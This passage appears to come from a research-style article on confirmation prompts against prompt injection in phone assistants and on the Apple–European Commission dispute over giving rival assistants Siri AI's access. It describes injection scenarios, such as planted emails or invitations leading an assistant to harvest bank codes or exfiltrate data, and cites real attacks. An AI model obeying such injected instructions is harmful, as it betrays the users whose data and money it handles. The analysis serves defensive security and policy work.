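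One group had to approve every action. For a second group, a model decided which actions needed approval, and it included all seven unrequested ones. The third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The table shows how often people approved some of the unrequested actions when they saw a prompt:

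| Unrequested action | Asked about everything | Model chose when to ask | User's own "ask" rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

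Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since a traveler might want the flight confirmed. But 17 of the 35 people who set rules approved at least one action they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

The third group's higher rate doesn't prove that setting rules made people careless, because they saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had marked "ask". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, although it looks like the cautious middle option. Claude's setting that requires approval before each use of a phone tool has the same limitation.

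These results give a rough idea of how much a confirmation might help on a phone. In the earlier invented example, the model obeys an injection half the time, and a confirmation appears in 90% of those cases. If users approve 40% of the harmful actions, as Yan's first group did with unrequested ones, the attack causes harm 23% of the time. If they approve 86%, as Anthropic's testers did, it causes harm about 44% of the time. Without confirmations, it would cause harm 50% of the time.

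Neither experiment tested a subtler attack, in which the user expects the action and only a detail is wrong. The closest evidence comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants readily noticed when the agent's code failed visibly, but they often missed hidden defects in code that passed the available checks, even when they felt confident. They were reviewing finished code rather than answering prompts, but a prompt to send a message to "Mum" presents the same kind of problem if the number behind the name is a stranger's.

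### Five tries

An attacker may get more than one chance. As an invented illustration, suppose a user approves an unwanted action 20% of the time, and the attacker gets five independent tries. The user refuses all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

In practice, repeated attempts on the same person aren't independent. Someone who has just refused to send their calendar to a stranger may become suspicious, stop the task or delete the invitation, which makes the next attempt less likely to work. But habituation can make the next attempt more likely to work, especially if the person sees many ordinary requests in between.

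People also differ, so a 20% average could mean that one person in five approves every request and the other four always refuse. Five tries on a random user would then succeed only 20% of the time, because repeating the request wouldn't change anyone's answer. The 67% figure fits an attacker who sends the same invitation to five unrelated people and needs only one to approve.

### The case for asking

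Without a prompt, an assistant can delete a photo or send a message before the user knows. A prompt pauses the action until the user answers, so it protects even a user who has looked away. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), by contrast, participants supervised an agent by watching a playback of its work, and letting it continue counted as approval.

People can also use prompts with some success. Yan's first group approved 94% of the actions their tasks required and blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones. A 60% block rate is far from reliable, but without prompts all the unrequested actions would have gone ahead.

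People might pay more attention to prompts if they saw fewer of them. *How to Ask For Permission*, by Felt, Egelman and colleagues, proposed guidelines for when a platform should interrupt the user, with the aim of showing fewer warnings. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) cites earlier work suggesting that reversible or low-risk requests don't justify prompts, because prompts habituate users, and that a record the user can check later would be enough. Siri AI similarly asks mainly about high-risk actions.

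Data on how people use Claude Code gives some support for this. Users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But they may reject a plan only because they want the work done differently, so the higher rate doesn't show that they would notice an attack.

Yan's results are less encouraging. Letting a model decide when to ask reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10, but people approved slightly more of the unrequested actions, 46% instead of 40%. The study took participants about 11 minutes, so it couldn't show whether fewer prompts would keep people attentive over weeks or months.

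Asking less often also means relying more on the component that decides when to ask. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those. A person who sees fewer prompts might catch more, but these results give little reason to expect users to catch what the check misses.

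## The dispute over giving other assistants the same access as Siri

Siri AI is missing from iPhones in the European Union because Apple and the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, disagree about how far Apple must open iOS to rival assistants. Apple says the Commission wants it to remove the barriers between apps. The Commission says Apple could open the system safely and has chosen not to.

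The dispute is over the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms many other businesses need to reach their customers. The European Commission designates each platform separately, and its list includes iOS and iPadOS. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must let outside developers use, free of charge, the same hardware and software features that its own services use. The Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* gives the maximum fine under the DMA as 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches.

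The access rivals can demand depends on what Apple's own services can do, so releasing Siri AI on EU iPhones would immediately let them demand much more. *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) explains that the Mac and the Vision Pro headset aren't affected because the Commission hasn't designated their operating systems. Apple therefore offers Siri AI on both in the EU.

### Apple's case

Apple announced Siri AI's delay in the EU on 8 June 2026, the day it introduced the product. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple argues that under the regulators' "extreme interpretation", any assistant would get direct access to private data and control of other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. Apple says such an assistant could read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app without the user's continuing oversight.

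Apple had argued this more fully a month earlier, in a case about Android. In April, the Commission had drafted measures that would require Google to give other companies' assistants access to the Android features its Gemini assistant uses. The measures had no legal effect on Apple, but Apple (2026) sent the Commission a long response, partly out of concern that the same reading of the law could extend to iOS.

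Apple mainly argues that the April draft would have undermined the sandbox by letting any Android app run the actions other apps offer and control those apps by imitating the user's taps. An assistant that followed an injected instruction could then cause harm across the phone. Apple cites SharkBot, a banking trojan that used Android's accessibility features to read other apps, intercept login codes and start fraudulent transfers.

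Apple also objects to relying on consent. It cites a survey of 205 people about permissions for AI agents, in which 90% granted too much access. When an agent wrongly claimed to need certain data, 78.2% agreed to share it. Yet the draft called for Google to avoid "unnecessary recurring prompts" and to leave any vetting of developers to neutral third parties.

Apple's alternative is to put a component of the operating system between the rival assistant and the rest of the phone. In June it called this the Trusted System Agent. Apple has published few details, but its May response describes a "trusted OS agent" that presumably works in much the same way:

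1. The user asks a rival assistant for something, and the assistant passes a request to the system agent in ordinary language.
2. The agent limits the data that reaches the assistant and can withhold especially sensitive material.
3. If the assistant proposes an action, the agent checks it and asks the user to confirm where appropriate.
4. The agent turns the request into an action on the phone, so the assistant never controls another app directly.

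Apple offered to launch Siri AI in the EU while introducing this system over 18 months. The Commission refused.

Apple's objections to the DMA extend beyond assistants, and in September 2025 it asked the EU to repeal the law (Apple, 2025). That is a reason to examine its security argument closely, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### The Commission's case

The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered the next day that the decision to withhold Siri AI was "Apple's and Apple's only". *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Regnier said Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption. He said the Commission would not grant one, just as a police officer would not excuse a driver from the speed limit.

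The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Apple describes the 18 months as time to build a safe system. But Siri AI would have been on sale during that time with abilities that rivals didn't yet have, and the Commission holds that rivals are entitled to equivalent access at launch. Apple hasn't published a schedule showing which features rivals would have received and when, so outsiders can't judge how unequal access would have been.

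The Commission's worry about Siri AI's head start is reasonable. Someone who has spent a year and a half using Siri AI to search messages and book restaurants may not switch when a rival gains the same abilities. Developers might also build actions for Siri AI first and see little reason to support other assistants.

On security, the Commission relies on an exception in Article 6(7) that lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its system, if it can justify them. The Commission therefore doesn't think it is asking Apple to choose between access and safety. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* reports that Regnier also said Apple had failed to develop a solution that met the EU's own privacy and security standards.

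The European Commission has been less clear about what a safe solution would look like on an iPhone. Its two detailed decisions on iOS cover connected devices, such as smartwatches and headphones, and Apple's process for handling developers' requests. For assistants, it says rivals should get access "subject to user consent". Consent is weak protection against injected instructions, because a user who consents can't know what instructions a stranger's email will later contain.

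### What the Commission decided for Android

The Commission's final decision on Android, in July 2026, was more cautious than its April draft. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) compares the two. The Commission kept 12 of the 13 features in the draft and dropped one, which covered proactive suggestions. It also allowed Google to restrict five of the remaining features to assistants that pass a certification process:

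| Restricted feature | What an assistant can do with it |
|---|---|
| Centralized access to app data | Search data that apps store in shared databases on the phone |
| Context-aware intelligence | Offer suggestions continuously, using inputs such as the phone's sensors |
| Structured on-device integration | Run actions that other apps offer, much as Siri AI does |
| Screen automation | Operate other apps by imitating the user |
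| System integration | Open apps and change settings |

Google can certify assistants itself or approve another body to do it. The criteria must be transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory. They require an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" and the company behind it to keep up with newly discovered AI vulnerabilities and have procedures for monitoring the assistant's resilience. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if Google has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users serious and immediate harm.

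This answers several of the objections Apple made to the April draft. It also departs from the Commission's earlier decision on connected devices for the iPhone. There, the Commission held that Apple couldn't exclude other companies just because it didn't trust them, since nobody outside Apple could verify that judgment. Wolters Kluwer finds the change hard to reconcile with the earlier reasoning and suggests that the Commission probably sees AI agents as riskier than headphones. If so, the Commission has accepted part of Apple's case.

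One problem with the new scheme is that Google will set the tests for its competitors and choose the body that hears their appeals. Another is that there is no agreed measure of "adequately hardened". Even the most robust model in the agent-swarm tests sometimes failed, so requiring complete resistance would exclude every assistant, including Google's. A lower pass mark would let in assistants that attackers can still mislead.

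Certification is also not required for live input from the microphone, camera and screen, which is among the 12 features but not the five restricted ones. A phone's screen shows private messages as well as text from strangers, so an uncertified assistant with this feature and an internet connection could have all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Other conditions, such as user consent, may still limit this.

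### Does it matter who runs the assistant?

The technical question underlying the legal argument is whether safety depends on who operates an assistant or on the checks the system applies. Apple has a reason to give Siri AI more access than its rivals if the operator matters, but if safety depends on the checks, Apple could apply the same ones to every assistant.

Prompt injection doesn't justify giving Siri AI more access than other assistants. Apple's examples of the risk involve honest companies. In one, disclosed by researchers in January 2026, a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot send out a user's personal data after one click. Apple also cites a study in which all 13 of the leading models tested were vulnerable to injected instructions. Nothing suggests that Apple's models are immune, and RSAC's researchers have already misled one of them. Siri AI therefore needs limits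 on its actions as much as Claude does.

Those limits could be the same for actions, because the risk evaluation that iOS runs before Siri AI acts is separate from the model. If Siri AI or Claude tried to delete a user's photos, iOS could in principle examine the request and ask for the same confirmation. Apple might have to redesign parts of the system, because the check also uses information about the current state of the phone, and an outside assistant keeps much of its conversation on its own servers. Apple's proposed intermediary is one way to approach this engineering problem.

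It is harder to give other assistants the same ability as Siri to read a user's data. Suppose a user lets a rival assistant search all their messages, and an invitation planted by an attacker tells it to collect the security codes sent by their bank. Once the messages reach the assistant company's servers, the codes could be sent to the attacker from there, as data could in the ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT, and no check in iOS would stop this. Even if the company is honest, the user depends on how well it has secured its tools.

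Third-party apps can't currently read existing texts, and wider access would remove that protection for anyone who agreed to it. A dishonest company could offer a free assistant, persuade people to tap Allow, and then keep copies of their messages without needing an injection.

The table shows how three possible arrangements would deal with each danger. Its entries are inferred from the proposals, because nobody has published a test comparing the arrangements on an iPhone.

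| Arrangement | An honest assistant that an email misleads | A dishonest company |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access after consent | Only the assistant's own defenses | Little protection once the user agrees |
| Direct access after certification | A better-tested assistant, with no guarantee | Harder to gain access; suspension if evidence emerges |
| Requests through a system agent | Less data released, and checks on actions | Less data released, but the company can keep what it gets |

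Apple's intermediary looks safest in this comparison, though its safety depends on details Apple hasn't given. Apple calls it "AI-native" and expects it to understand requests in ordinary language, which suggests it would include a language model. An attacker might then mislead the intermediary as well as the assistant. The intermediary might also be unable to reliably tell whether a request came from the user. For example, a misled assistant could use ordinary words to ask it to forward last week's emails to an accountant, and the intermediary would need the user's original request to detect anything wrong. Apple says actions should stay within the user's expressed intent, but doesn't say how the intermediary would determine that intent.

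Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reports that Apple's proposal protected privacy by limiting the data that assistants could access. One question is whether Siri AI would face the same limits. If it could search a user's whole message history while rivals received only selected extracts, rivals would be safer but less useful, and the Commission would have good grounds to call that unequal.

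Apple responds that the maker of the operating system is in a different position from other developers, because users chose to trust it and regulators hold it responsible. This argument has some merit, since Apple can't steal data and disappear as an unknown developer could. But Apple also competes with the companies it would be restricting, and its position doesn't guarantee restraint with data, as Magid's findings about the older Siri and WhatsApp showed.

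Apple probably overstates how much access it would have to give other assistants. In its May response, it argues that Article 6(7) is a "parity provision", which covers only what the gatekeeper's own services can do. Siri AI acts in other apps mainly through App Intents, actions that developers choose to offer. On Apple's own reading, a rival could demand to run those actions but not to operate a banking app by tapping through its screens. That is much less than the "nearly unlimited access" to the device that Apple described in June. Apple had some reason for concern, though, because the April draft for Android also covered uses that Google itself didn't offer.

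The strongest case for treating companies differently is therefore about bulk access to private data. Apple could let any assistant request an action and apply the same check to all of them, while demanding more of companies that want to copy a user's messages to their servers. The Android decision instead requires the same certificate for running another app's actions and for searching stored data.

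### The position in December 2026

Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September without Siri AI on EU iPhones, and by early December it still hadn't announced a date for launching it there. The tone has improved since June. Tim Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, held a video call on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). In October, Apple added a footnote to its product announcements saying it was working constructively with the EU (Schwuchow, 2026, *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*).

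Aymeric (2026), in *Siri AI*, relays Bloomberg's expectation that nothing will arrive before 2027 and that the wait could be much longer. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2 November 2026) cites a journalist's remark that the situation was more hopeful than Apple's footnote implied, and includes a guess that Siri AI will arrive with iOS 27.5 in spring 2027. Its optimism is second-hand, and it reports no agreement or court case about Siri AI.

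The Commission has little direct power to force a launch. It says Apple is free to decide which products to release, so keeping Siri AI off EU iPhones doesn't appear to break the DMA. We also won't soon learn from the Android decision how certification works in practice, because Google has until August 2027 to comply with most of it and until August 2028 for the feature that lets users wake an assistant by voice. If Apple launches in the spring, it may have to settle the terms for rival assistants on the iPhone before anyone has seen Google's version work.
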